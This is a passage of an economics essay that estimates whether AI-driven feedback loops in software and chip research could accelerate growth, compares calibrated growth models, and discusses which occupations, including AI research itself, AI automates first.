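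Most of the estimates measure how much less computation a program uses to do the same thing. They leave out improvements in what software can do, and including those would raise r. They also treat researchers as the only input, but AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and allowing for that lowers r. According to Forethought, Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range after allowing for limits on experiments. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made both adjustments and got 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought puts the chance that software progress would accelerate by itself at about 50%, if nobody deliberately slows it down.

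Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability* gives a newer estimate. It combines data on how much computation language models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with three estimates of training efficiency. Efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so their ratio, r, is 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52.

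In Tadepalli's model, people still do some of the research, so the work left to them also has to shrink fast enough. He measures this by the length of the tasks AI can complete. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He estimates that with each doubling, AI takes over about 60% of the research work still left to people. After he removes the part of the trend that came from more computing power, this second ratio is 3.45, well above the required 1.

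This suggests that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random within their ranges, progress accelerated in 49% of cases, and efficiency alone prevented it in 37%. He warns that 49% isn't a probability of an intelligence explosion. The second ratio also rests on only 96 test tasks and on the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. That assumption ignores work that is short but hard to check.

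### If experiments need more chips

Erdil and Barnett accept in their Epoch AI essay that a software loop would have about even odds of continuing to accelerate if researchers' effort were the only input, but they think it probably isn't the only one. Of the fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each at three- to fourfold a year. They infer that software progress depends on experiments, though this pattern doesn't show how well extra researchers could make up for a lack of experiments.

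Suppose first that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments, σ, is 1, and that computing power has an exponent of two-thirds in research input. Ho and Whitfill use growth rates of 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for researchers, again on a logarithmic scale. With these values, research input has grown at about 1.15 and software at 1.1, so λ/β is 0.96. But the loop adds only researchers, whose exponent is one-third, so its strength is 0.96/3, or about 0.32, far below the required 1.

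If σ is below 1, the loop also weakens as it runs, because extra researchers add less and less. For example, suppose researchers and experiments have equal weight and λ/β is 3, which is near the top of the estimates. With the σ of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett borrow from American manufacturing, progress accelerates only until software is five times as efficient as at the start. This fits their claim that the loop would stall within a factor of ten. If λ/β were below 2 instead, progress would never accelerate.

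However, the result is very sensitive to σ. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reply to their essay, uses a σ of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, though at that speed a year's usual progress would take 12 days. With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 would limit the speedup to about fivefold. In the example above, raising σ from 0.7 to 0.83 lets progress accelerate until software is 32 times as efficient, rather than five times.

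The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which is some reason to prefer a higher σ. This evidence is weaker if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models. The two estimates by Whitfill and Wu described earlier disagree because they treat this requirement differently.

Better software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If an experiment means training a model to a given level of ability, doubling training efficiency allows twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs would then grow with S, and the strength of the loop in the first calculation would rise from 0.32 back to 0.96. So whether small experiments can show what will work in large models matters at least as much as the exact returns to research. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already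 extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but say that nobody has enough data to settle the question.

### Better chips, and more of them

Research on chips gives a second way to increase the number of AI researchers. The β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chip density implies a λ/β of about 5, and Forethought starts from a similar figure for chip technology in an earlier report by Davidson. It then makes several rough adjustments:

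- People's work is perhaps 60% of the input to chip research, which lowers the figure to about 3.
- Better chips allow companies to train more capable models as well as run more copies, which might double it to 6.
- Returns will probably fall as engineers use up the easier improvements, which suggests 4.
- Present chip designs may be close to physical limits, which suggests something lower still.

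Forethought concludes that r for chips is well above 1, and gives a 65% chance that this loop would accelerate by itself. The adjustments are guesses, but the original estimate would still be above 1 if it were cut by three-quarters.

The figure of 5 leaves out delays. A company can install better software almost at once, but a better chip design adds no researchers until a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them. Chip research also depends on expensive physical equipment. Multiplying by 60% accounts for this only if σ is 1, so a shortage of equipment could slow the loop more than estimated.

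The third loop is building more chips, which applies the automated production described in the previous section to one supply chain. If robots do all the work, r is exactly 1, because twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1, although scarce materials could lower it. Forethought gives this loop an 80% chance of accelerating, the highest of any loop, but this loop also requires the most automation of ordinary work.

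The loops reinforce each other because their values of r add up. If doubling cumulative research multiplies software efficiency by 2^r₁ and the computing power from better chips by 2^r₂, it multiplies the number of AI researchers by 2^(r₁+r₂). Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and 90% if AI also builds the chips. These probabilities don't account for regulation and other human delays. All the loops would be weak if extra intelligence did little to speed up research.

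### A network of research sectors

Such connections between research sectors are central to the growth model of Davidson and colleagues. Faster chips, for example, run more AI researchers, who then improve software. Alongside this technological loop is an economic loop, in which some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

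In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but automates only 5% of other sectors. The model still reaches a singularity within six years.

A simplified example with only software and chips shows how 5% can matter so much. Suppose AI does all software research and a share f of chip research, and σ is 1. One percent more AI researchers adds one percent to software research and f percent to chip research. The loop accelerates if

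r for software + f × (r for chips) > 1

If r is 0.8 for software and 5 for chips, progress from software research alone would slow down. If AI also does 5% of chip research (f = 0.05), the sum is 0.8 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.05, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. If r for software were 0.5, AI would have to do at least a tenth of chip research for the sum to reach 1.

That calculation depends heavily on assuming σ = 1, which lets a small automated share of tasks raise chip research without limit. If σ between tasks is 0.5 and people still do 95% of them, even infinitely productive machines can raise chip research by only 11% (1/0.95² ≈ 1.11). With low substitution, an automated share that stays at 5% isn't enough, and the forecast depends on how quickly AI takes over the other 95%.

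A sum just above the threshold, such as 1.05, produces slow acceleration at first, so a singularity within six years also requires rapid initial progress or strong loops. The calibration bases its speed on recent trends, from a period when companies were adding staff and chips very quickly. The simulation also assumes that software research is already fully automated, so the six years don't include the time needed to get there. The useful finding is that loops too weak to cause acceleration separately may do so together.

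### How strong the loop is now

People still do much of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to measure the loop as it operates today, by multiplying the elasticities along it. Progress in AI sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the same ratio as r. The estimate is 1, because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year.

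The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Models trained with twice the computing power score about 4.5 points higher. If more efficient software has the same effect as more computing power, doubling software efficiency also adds about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

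Nobody has measured that response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from one company's models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that a newer model makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by a little under 50%, about half of what the loop needs.

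The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and more productive researchers speed up only part of the research. If researchers provide a third of research input and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises research effort by only 59%, or 3% per point.

But an average can also hide a recent rise. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response per point to keep increasing, because an AI that can do most of a research project adds much more than one that completes lines of code.

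The 15% threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they cite is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With the same growth in research input, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But research input may also have grown faster than they assume, now that companies use so many AI agents, and that would raise the threshold. The calculation gives some reason to think the loop wasn't sustaining itself by mid-2026, but the margin is too small for much confidence.

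### Progress that stays narrow

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help it do useful work elsewhere. The loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI might become very good at making programs run faster, because a computer can check the result in seconds, without becoming much better at running a hotel or planning a clinical trial.

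Progress in algorithms could also come in spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's running cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half, so efficiency only doubles. Progress then stops until someone improves the other process.

Limits on training data could widen the gap between narrow and broad capabilities. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from which of their own attempts succeed, but in biology the feedback may have to come from slow and expensive experiments. A system that is very good at AI research might still discover ways to learn from much less data, which would also help with other kinds of work.

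### From better AI to GDP

A higher score on a capability index adds nothing to GDP until somebody uses the AI to make something or to do research outside AI. The measured effect so far is small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

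This brings back the labour and research elasticities. Let p be the share of production labour that AI supplies and q its share of research input outside AI. If software becomes one percent more efficient, the same chips can run one percent more AI workers. With a labour elasticity of 1 and a research elasticity of 0.35, output eventually rises by

p + 0.35·q percent

Suppose AI supplies 2% of production labour and 20% of research. The gain is then 0.02% through production and 0.07% through research. If AI later supplies 40% of production labour and 80% of research, the gains are 0.40% through production and 0.28% through research. Research contributes more when AI's share of production labour is below about a third of its share of research.

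Larger software gains follow the same pattern as the earlier comparisons. Trammell and Korinek's estimate of 10 million AI researchers assumed software as efficient as the brain. If the software were 100 times as efficient, the same Nvidia chips could run a billion. If efficiency triples each year, reaching that level would take about four years, even without acceleration.

If the billion AI workers could do any job and all did ordinary work, they would raise the world's output by 16% with capital fixed and 28% once capital had adjusted. If they all did research outside AI, research input would rise 84-fold. Output would eventually be 4.7 times as high if laboratories and equipment grew in proportion, but only 46% higher if σ were 0.5 and nobody built more laboratories.

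Most of these gains would arrive after the improvement in software, because capital has to catch up and new drugs and materials still have to go through testing and production. The figure of a billion workers also holds only if companies stop using the chips for AI research. While the software loop is running, every chip a company uses for it is unavailable for work that would raise output now.

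## What calibrated models attribute to each route

To forecast output from elasticities, a modeller also has to assume how much work AI does, how quickly it takes on more, and how much of that work goes to research. Economists have built several models with numbers for these assumptions. The models differ widely in how much of AI's effect on output comes through new ideas, with about 2% in one and nearly all of it in another.

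Charles Jones helped build both models, and both use Bloom and colleagues' estimates of the returns to research. They differ mainly in how they classify automation that research made possible. The first model counts everything AI does in ordinary jobs as production, while in the second, research improves machines, which lets them take over ordinary jobs.

### Adding up cost savings

The simplest estimates cover production only. Korinek and colleagues write the usual formula as

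TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here m is the share of people's work, weighted by pay, that AI can affect, d is the share of that work actually done with AI, and a is the log productivity gain on the work done with AI. Multiplying by labour's share of income, 0.6, turns a share of pay into a share of output.

Under Hulten's theorem, a small cost saving in a task raises TFP by the percentage saved times the task's share of spending. If a task takes up 2% of spending and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%. Daron Acemoglu applied this method to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. According to Jones and Tonetti, he found that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year.

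After ten years, the gain is less than 1% in one case and about 7% in the other. The same theory can produce both results because its formula multiplies three uncertain numbers, and making each a little over twice as large raises the result tenfold.

The formula also values research only at its cost. Suppose R&D takes up 3.5% of GDP and AI makes it 20% cheaper. The formula counts a saving of 0.7% of GDP, or about 1.2% once capital has adjusted. If laboratories instead keep their budgets and do 25% more research, a research elasticity of 0.35 implies that output eventually rises by 8%. After ten years, technology would be 2% to 3% more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

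Hulten's theorem doesn't capture this because it assumes an efficient economy, in which spending on an activity reflects its full value. Most of the benefits of research go to people who didn't pay for it, so spending on research doesn't reflect its full value.

### The Anthropic Institute model

Korinek and colleagues add research to the task formula in a model of the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the model in September 2026. It has three scenarios, and the economists don't assign probabilities to them. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

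The table gives each scenario's main assumptions and results for the start of 2030. The last four rows compare the economy with what it would have been without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
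| Capital | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Stock of ideas | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms invest in machines to do the automated work. In the extreme scenario, an unemployment rate of nearly 12% offsets part of the gain.

Growth in the stock of ideas, A, accounts for about 2% of the GDP gain in the extreme scenario and about 4% in the modest one. The assumed supply of capital matters much more. GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 21% if investors respond only weakly to higher returns, and by 43% if they supply as much capital as firms want at the old return.

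### Why research adds so little by 2030

In the model, research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, and that share rises from 3.5% in 2024 to 4.1% in 2030. A 32% larger economy therefore does 32% more research. AI helps research no more than it helps other activities, because researchers buy the same goods and services as everyone else.

A 32% increase in research can raise the growth rate of ideas by at most 32%, from 1.67% a year to about 2.2%. Ideas grow by 2.02% in the last year before 2030, less than this maximum, because research input is lower at the start of that year. Most of the increase in research also comes after 2027, and even four full years of 32% more research would put ideas only 1.9% ahead of where they would otherwise be.

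The research elasticity of 0.35 limits the long-run gain from 32% more research to about 10%, but it makes almost no difference by 2030 because ideas have hardly become harder to find by then. With β set to zero, as in Romer's model, the stock of ideas would be about 0.65% ahead instead of 0.61%. The dispute over whether the elasticity is 0.2 or 0.6 therefore hardly matters for this forecast. Duplication matters more, since halving λ would roughly halve the gain.

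Research would matter much more over several decades, even under the same assumptions. Suppose the direct gain from AI in production stayed at its 2030 level. Higher output would fund more research, and the resulting ideas would raise output again. The stock of ideas would eventually be about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, and research would account for 35% of the total gain in output (measured in logarithms). But getting halfway to that point would take over 20 years.

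The result depends much more on how much research AI does. If research input were twice its old path for the three years before 2030, the same equation would put ideas 4.5% ahead of their old path. With ten times the research, they would be 32% ahead, which matches the entire GDP gain in the extreme scenario. If λ were 0.5 and β were 1.43, these gains would be 2% and 10%. All these estimates assume that laboratories and computing power grow along with the number of researchers.

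Accounting for research being mostly cognitive work wouldn't change much by itself. If a laboratory's staff did only cognitive work and their pay made up two-thirds of its costs, the extreme scenario's cost savings would make research about 10% cheaper relative to other goods. A large effect requires many more AI researchers.

The model also treats scientific ability like any other ability. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about when AI would be able to do eight tasks, and converted the answers into values of m. Doing a small firm's bookkeeping and making a discovery that deserves a Nobel Prize each add about 12% of knowledge work to what AI can do. Of the respondents, 39% expected AI to be capable of such a discovery by 2030, but in the model their answer affects research only through its effect on GDP.

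The economists also set AI's capabilities in advance, so new ideas in the model can't improve AI or automate more jobs. They describe the gains from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, as "hard-coded" into the assumed productivity gains. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model, adds that the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement. In that case, AI research could be responsible for much of the 32%, even though the model counts nearly all of it as production.

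The 2% is therefore a poor estimate of what would be lost without automated research. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound", and Anthropic reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### When research produces the automation

In other models, research determines how much work machines can do. Spending on AI research in GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, improves chips and software. The additional effective computing power then allows AI to take over more tasks. Korinek and colleagues consider such models a better comparison for their extreme scenario than conventional forecasts are.

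Jones and Tonetti link research and automation in a model of the whole economy. Ideas make both people and machines more productive, but improve machines much faster. When a machine becomes cheaper than a person at some task, firms switch to the machine. The larger economy then pays for more research, which uses the same mix of people and machines as the production of goods.

The model has no natural way to separate the contributions of production and research, and separate figures are not reported. Without new ideas, machines would stop improving, and automation would soon stop too. Nearly all lasting growth in output per person therefore depends on research, but most of the effect of research comes from machines doing ordinary work. That gain can correctly be attributed to either research or broad automation.

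The forecasts use two assumptions about machines. In the slower case, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at the same tasks, which Jones and Tonetti estimate has been the average for American business since 1950. In the faster case, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the newest results in slides from May 2026:

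- If automation continues as in the past, income per person is about 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 15% above it in 2060.
- If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 7.3% a year in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when income is 3.2 times its old trend.

Both simulations start in 2020. Growth in the faster case begins at 4.7%, well above US growth in the 2020s, so it is safer to read 2040 as 20 years after machines start improving at the simulated rate.

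In their slower forecast, Jones and Tonetti put the gain for 2060 at 19% in January and 13% in March. They warn that the numbers may change again, partly because their automation estimates come from ChatGPT. In every version of this forecast, growth speeds up only slowly.

In the March version, Jones and Tonetti also compared an economy where people always keep 3% of tasks with one where machines eventually take all of them. In the slower case, the two paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, until late in this century. In the faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

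### Why the two cases diverge

If output rises by 1%, research also rises by 1%, because it gets a constant share of output. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and β to 3, so ideas eventually rise by a third of a percent. These ideas improve machines and lead to more automation, which raises output per person by a further 0.95% in the slower case and 2.06% in the faster one. Growth is explosive only if this further increase is above 1%.

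λ/β is one third in both cases. The difference between steady and explosive growth comes entirely from how much each new idea improves machines, which published estimates of the research elasticity don't measure.

The 0.95 is close enough to 1 that details of the calibration matter. Bloom and colleagues' β of about 3 applies when research is measured by the number of researchers, but Jones and Tonetti measure it in units of output. If wages rise 2% for every 1% rise in ideas, the conversion that Korinek and colleagues use would increase β to about 5 and reduce the 0.95 to 0.57. The 0.95 is easier to defend once machines do most research.

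Part of the slow acceleration also comes from outside the loop. To match past growth, Jones and Tonetti assume other influences on TFP currently reduce it by 0.6% a year. They let this drag fade to zero, which raises growth even if automation doesn't speed up.

### What happens to the displaced workers

Jones and Tonetti illustrate the importance of weak links with an extreme example. Suppose cognitive workers earn a third of GDP, and AI suddenly does all their work in unlimited quantities at no cost. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, GDP rises by only about 19% (18% in the paper). With σ = 0.5, it rises by 50%.

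This calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, so it leaves out what the displaced workers do next. Suppose other workers also earn a third of GDP, capital earns the rest, and the displaced workers are just as productive in the remaining jobs. Moving them into those jobs doubles the workforce there. With σ = 0.3, GDP ends up 48% above its starting level if the capital stock stays the same, and 2.7 times its starting level once firms have added enough capital to bring its return back to normal.

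Retraining and investment would take years, and an office manager may never become a good electrician. But in the example, the same σ gives a gain of either 19% or 169%, depending on whether people and capital can move to the bottleneck. Much of the benefit of automating cognitive work would come from freeing people to do other work.

### The case for 4% to 5% growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that GDP growth won't keep pace with AI's abilities, which they expect to improve very quickly. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are not making a forecast.

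They recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Growth averaging 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, which would already be an enormous change. Growth averaging 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Since growth starts at around 2%, it would have to rise well above these averages later to reach the same incomes.

Moll and Imas list five conditions that all have to hold for double-digit growth:

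1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes, even as these become cheap. Spending could instead shift to personal services, or to goods that depend on scarce physical inputs.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI doesn't cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value.
5. Automated R&D makes technology grow explosively.

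The first three are good reasons to doubt forecasts that infer GDP directly from AI's abilities. The second is a version of the weak-link argument from the consumer's side. The third implies that a factory that could run without workers adds nothing to GDP until somebody pays to build it and others can afford its products.

The fifth condition is too strict a requirement for a single year of double-digit growth. In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic Institute model, rapid automation and investment are enough for GDP to grow by 15% in the last year before 2030, even though the growth rate of ideas rises by only 0.35 percentage points. Moll has bet that American GDP per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033, and he would probably lose in that scenario.

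Moll and Imas's argument is stronger against the expectation that research will produce double-digit growth without broad automation. Suppose the economy would otherwise grow 2% a year and research has to raise the average to 10% for a decade. With the Anthropic Institute model's values for λ and β, research input would have to jump at once to about 24 times its old path, whereas American research effort took most of a century to rise 23-fold. With both values halved, research input would have to jump to more than 120 times its old path.

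### Elasticities or the speed of automation

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a version of the Jones and Tonetti model with σ = 0.2, attributes more of it to timing. Its author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because he thinks robots will match a typical person at general work by around 2030. He reads the slower Jones forecast as implying that this happens in the 2040s or later.

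We can compare the two explanations with a formula from Jones and Tonetti. If capital's share of income is stable and the other influences on TFP have faded,

growth of output per person ≈ 0.5% + x / (1 − σ)

The 0.5% is how fast people improve at their tasks, and x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. The table shows the x needed for each growth rate.

| Growth of output per person | x if σ = 0.3 | x if σ = 0.5 |
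|---|---|---|
| 4.5% a year | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 10% a year | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 30% a year | 21% | 15% |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the required speed of automation by a little under a third. Raising growth from 4.5% to 30% requires automation to be more than seven times as fast. Plausible values of σ therefore vary too little to explain most of the disagreement between these forecasts, although a low σ is a large part of why growth stays slow when automation continues at its past pace.

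Jones and Tonetti estimate that x, the share of remaining human tasks automated each year, has averaged about 1.7% in American business since 1950. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios imply that AI alone automates about 0.4% of remaining human work a year in the modest case, 2.4% in the substantial case and 8.6% in the extreme case, ignoring any new tasks for people. The comparison is rough because the scenario figures weight tasks by pay and the historical estimate doesn't, but it suggests that the extreme scenario requires automation about five times as fast as in the past.

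Whether that is plausible depends mostly on evidence from outside growth theory. Bayesian Investor points out that the data behind the Jones and Tonetti estimates end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. He relies instead on the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and expects physical work to follow the same pattern. His point about the data is fair, but extending the trend to physical work is a big assumption, because progress on computer-based tasks is weak evidence of how soon firms can build, install and maintain enough robots.

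The speed and extent of automation also explain why Acemoglu's results differ from Aghion and Bunel's, even though they use much the same formula. The same two factors explain the 20-fold difference in GDP gains across the three Anthropic Institute scenarios, which share the same σ, capital supply and research elasticity.

The research elasticity matters more over decades and for whether growth eventually becomes explosive. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, reports that in the model of Davidson and colleagues, where research sectors reinforce each other, automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. That threshold depends on the estimated returns to research.

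| Source | Horizon | Routes included | Feedback allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | Production | None | Less than 0.1 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | Production | None | 0.7 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2030 | Production and research | Higher output pays for more research, but ideas don't lead to automation | GDP 1.6% to 32% higher, ideas 0.07% to 0.61% higher |
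| Jones, past trends continue | 2040 and 2060 | Production and research together | Ideas lead to automation, and higher output pays for more research | Income per person 4% higher in 2040 and 15% higher in 2060 |
| Jones, all machines improve like computers | 2040 | Production and research together | Same as above | Growth of 13% a year |
| Moll and Imas | 10 to 15 years | Production and research, without a single calibrated model | Explosive feedback is possible in theory but unlikely this soon | Growth of 4% to 5% a year as a baseline |

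## Which work AI takes over first

To forecast AI's effect on output, we need to know which input AI will increase, and when, as well as the two elasticities. If AI could do research years before it could do most other jobs, research might account for most of AI's effect on output in those years, even though production labour has the larger elasticity.

By contrast, Erdil and Barnett predicted in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that AI would automate a large share of ordinary work, across many industries, before it could fully take over research. A researcher has to use complicated software, coordinate with colleagues, keep a long project on course and often handle equipment. They reasoned that an AI with these abilities could already do many jobs that are more routine. They also thought AI companies would earn more from agents that do office work than from brilliant but narrow assistants for scientists.

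### The task lists

Erdil and Barnett's evidence comes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. It lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. They judged that an AI could do six of these, such as writing journal articles and applying for grants, with abstract reasoning alone, which covers language, logic, mathematics and coding. Only one of the six is among the five most important tasks. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they needed only abstract reasoning, complex computer use or physical presence. They concluded that much of research needs more than abstract reasoning.

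This is good evidence that a system that could only reason would not replace a medical scientist, but weaker evidence about the order in which tasks will be automated. The eight tasks that failed the test include preparing tissue samples and operating an electron microscope, which need hands, but also planning and directing a study, which mostly doesn't. AI agents have become much better at long computer-based projects since 2025.

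The task rated most important is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials, but that isn't the main reason laboratories hire scientists. Importance ratings don't measure how much time a task takes or whether someone else could do it. A laboratory could have AI design the experiments and technicians run them. It would then need fewer scientists, even though AI did none of the hands-on work.

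GPT-4.5's labels may also be unstable. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, had other language models judge how far AI could speed up each task in the same database. When the models had no evidence, changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, changed more than 20% of the labels. When the models had news articles and research abstracts to read, it changed under 1.6%. Stable labels can still be wrong, and news about AI is often promotional.

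The task descriptions are vague too. The first one for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost any of their work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a separate list of over 60 tasks for AI research, such as monitoring a training run, each rated from 0 to 5 for how much of it AI does now. The ratings are subjective, but repeating them every year would show which parts of the job were changing.

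A bigger problem is that Erdil and Barnett applied their test only to research jobs. Predicting the order in which AI will take over jobs requires applying the same test to the jobs expected to go first.

### Researchers compared with other workers

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and co-authors had GPT-4 rate O\*NET tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. A task scores 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, list the average score for each of 923 occupations. Some of them are:

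| Occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 1.00 |
| Receptionists | 0.53 |
| Medical scientists | 0.50 |
| Economists | 0.50 |
| Estate agents | 0.44 |
| Biochemists and biophysicists | 0.44 |
| Chemists | 0.39 |
| Shop assistants | 0.38 |
| Lorry drivers | 0.24 |
| Cashiers | 0.24 |
| Cleaners | 0.00 |

Mathematicians have the highest score. Medical scientists score above estate agents and shop assistants, two of Erdil and Barnett's examples of common jobs. Their third example, IT, fits the prediction better, since computer and mathematical occupations average 0.74.

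Other measures give different rankings. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists telemarketers and procurement clerks among the occupations that score high on some measures, and atmospheric and animal scientists among those that score high on others. Business and finance, computing, sales and office work are the most exposed groups when the review averages the measures.

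A score near 0.5 is particularly hard to interpret, because it could mean that AI alone would speed up half of the job, or that AI would speed up the whole job once someone built the right software. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rated the tasks again with newer models and more evidence, then adjusted the scores to match how people use Anthropic's Claude. The score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89, while the score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. The score for medical scientists, who work partly at a desk and partly in a laboratory, could plausibly move either way.

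Giving half credit to tasks that need additional software is also a choice. With half credit, Mouchel and colleagues count 30 million American workers in occupations that score above 0.5. With no credit the figure is 9 million, and with full credit it is 45 million.

These scores suggest that the division between desk work and physical work matters more than the division between research and other work. But none of them measures whether AI will replace workers. If AI halves the time an economist spends on every task, she may write twice as many papers.

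### Why research might come first

Researchers are expensive, so an AI that costs $50 an hour to run could be worth using in a laboratory long before it was at a reception desk. The supply of AI workers may also be limited at first. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. That is about 3 to 14 times the number of human researchers in the world, but only 1% to 5% of the global workforce. If these agents could do any desk job, firms would use them for the best-paid work first.

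This advantage could be brief. Epoch AI also estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a year from now, a job that costs $100 in computing today would cost about $8. The same chips could also run billions of agents if firms used smaller, more efficient models.

Ability matters a great deal in research. An exceptional researcher may achieve many times as much as an average one, whereas an exceptional cashier can't serve many times as many customers. Research also tolerates failure better than most work does. One successful idea in a hundred can make the whole effort worthwhile, but that success rate would be unacceptable in surgery or payroll. This tolerance for failure helps only where people can identify the good idea with little effort, as when they can test whether a program runs faster.

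AI research is also a good candidate for early automation because few rules require a person to do it, and because AI companies understand the work, employ the people who do it and have years of records from which to train a model. Medical research pays well and rewards exceptional ability too, but it is more heavily regulated and its tests cost more. These arguments give much more reason to expect early automation of AI research than of science in general.

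### What AI does in research

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI reaching the frontier of a field early. AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A proof needs no laboratory, and mathematicians or a computer can check it, so failed attempts use little more than computing time. These results came well before AI could run a shop or look after a patient, which is evidence against the simple view that AI will take over ordinary jobs before science. But few people are mathematicians, and solving problems is only part of their work.

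In AI research, automation has mostly followed the order that researchers expected. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and that coding would be automated first. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025.

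Claude has also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

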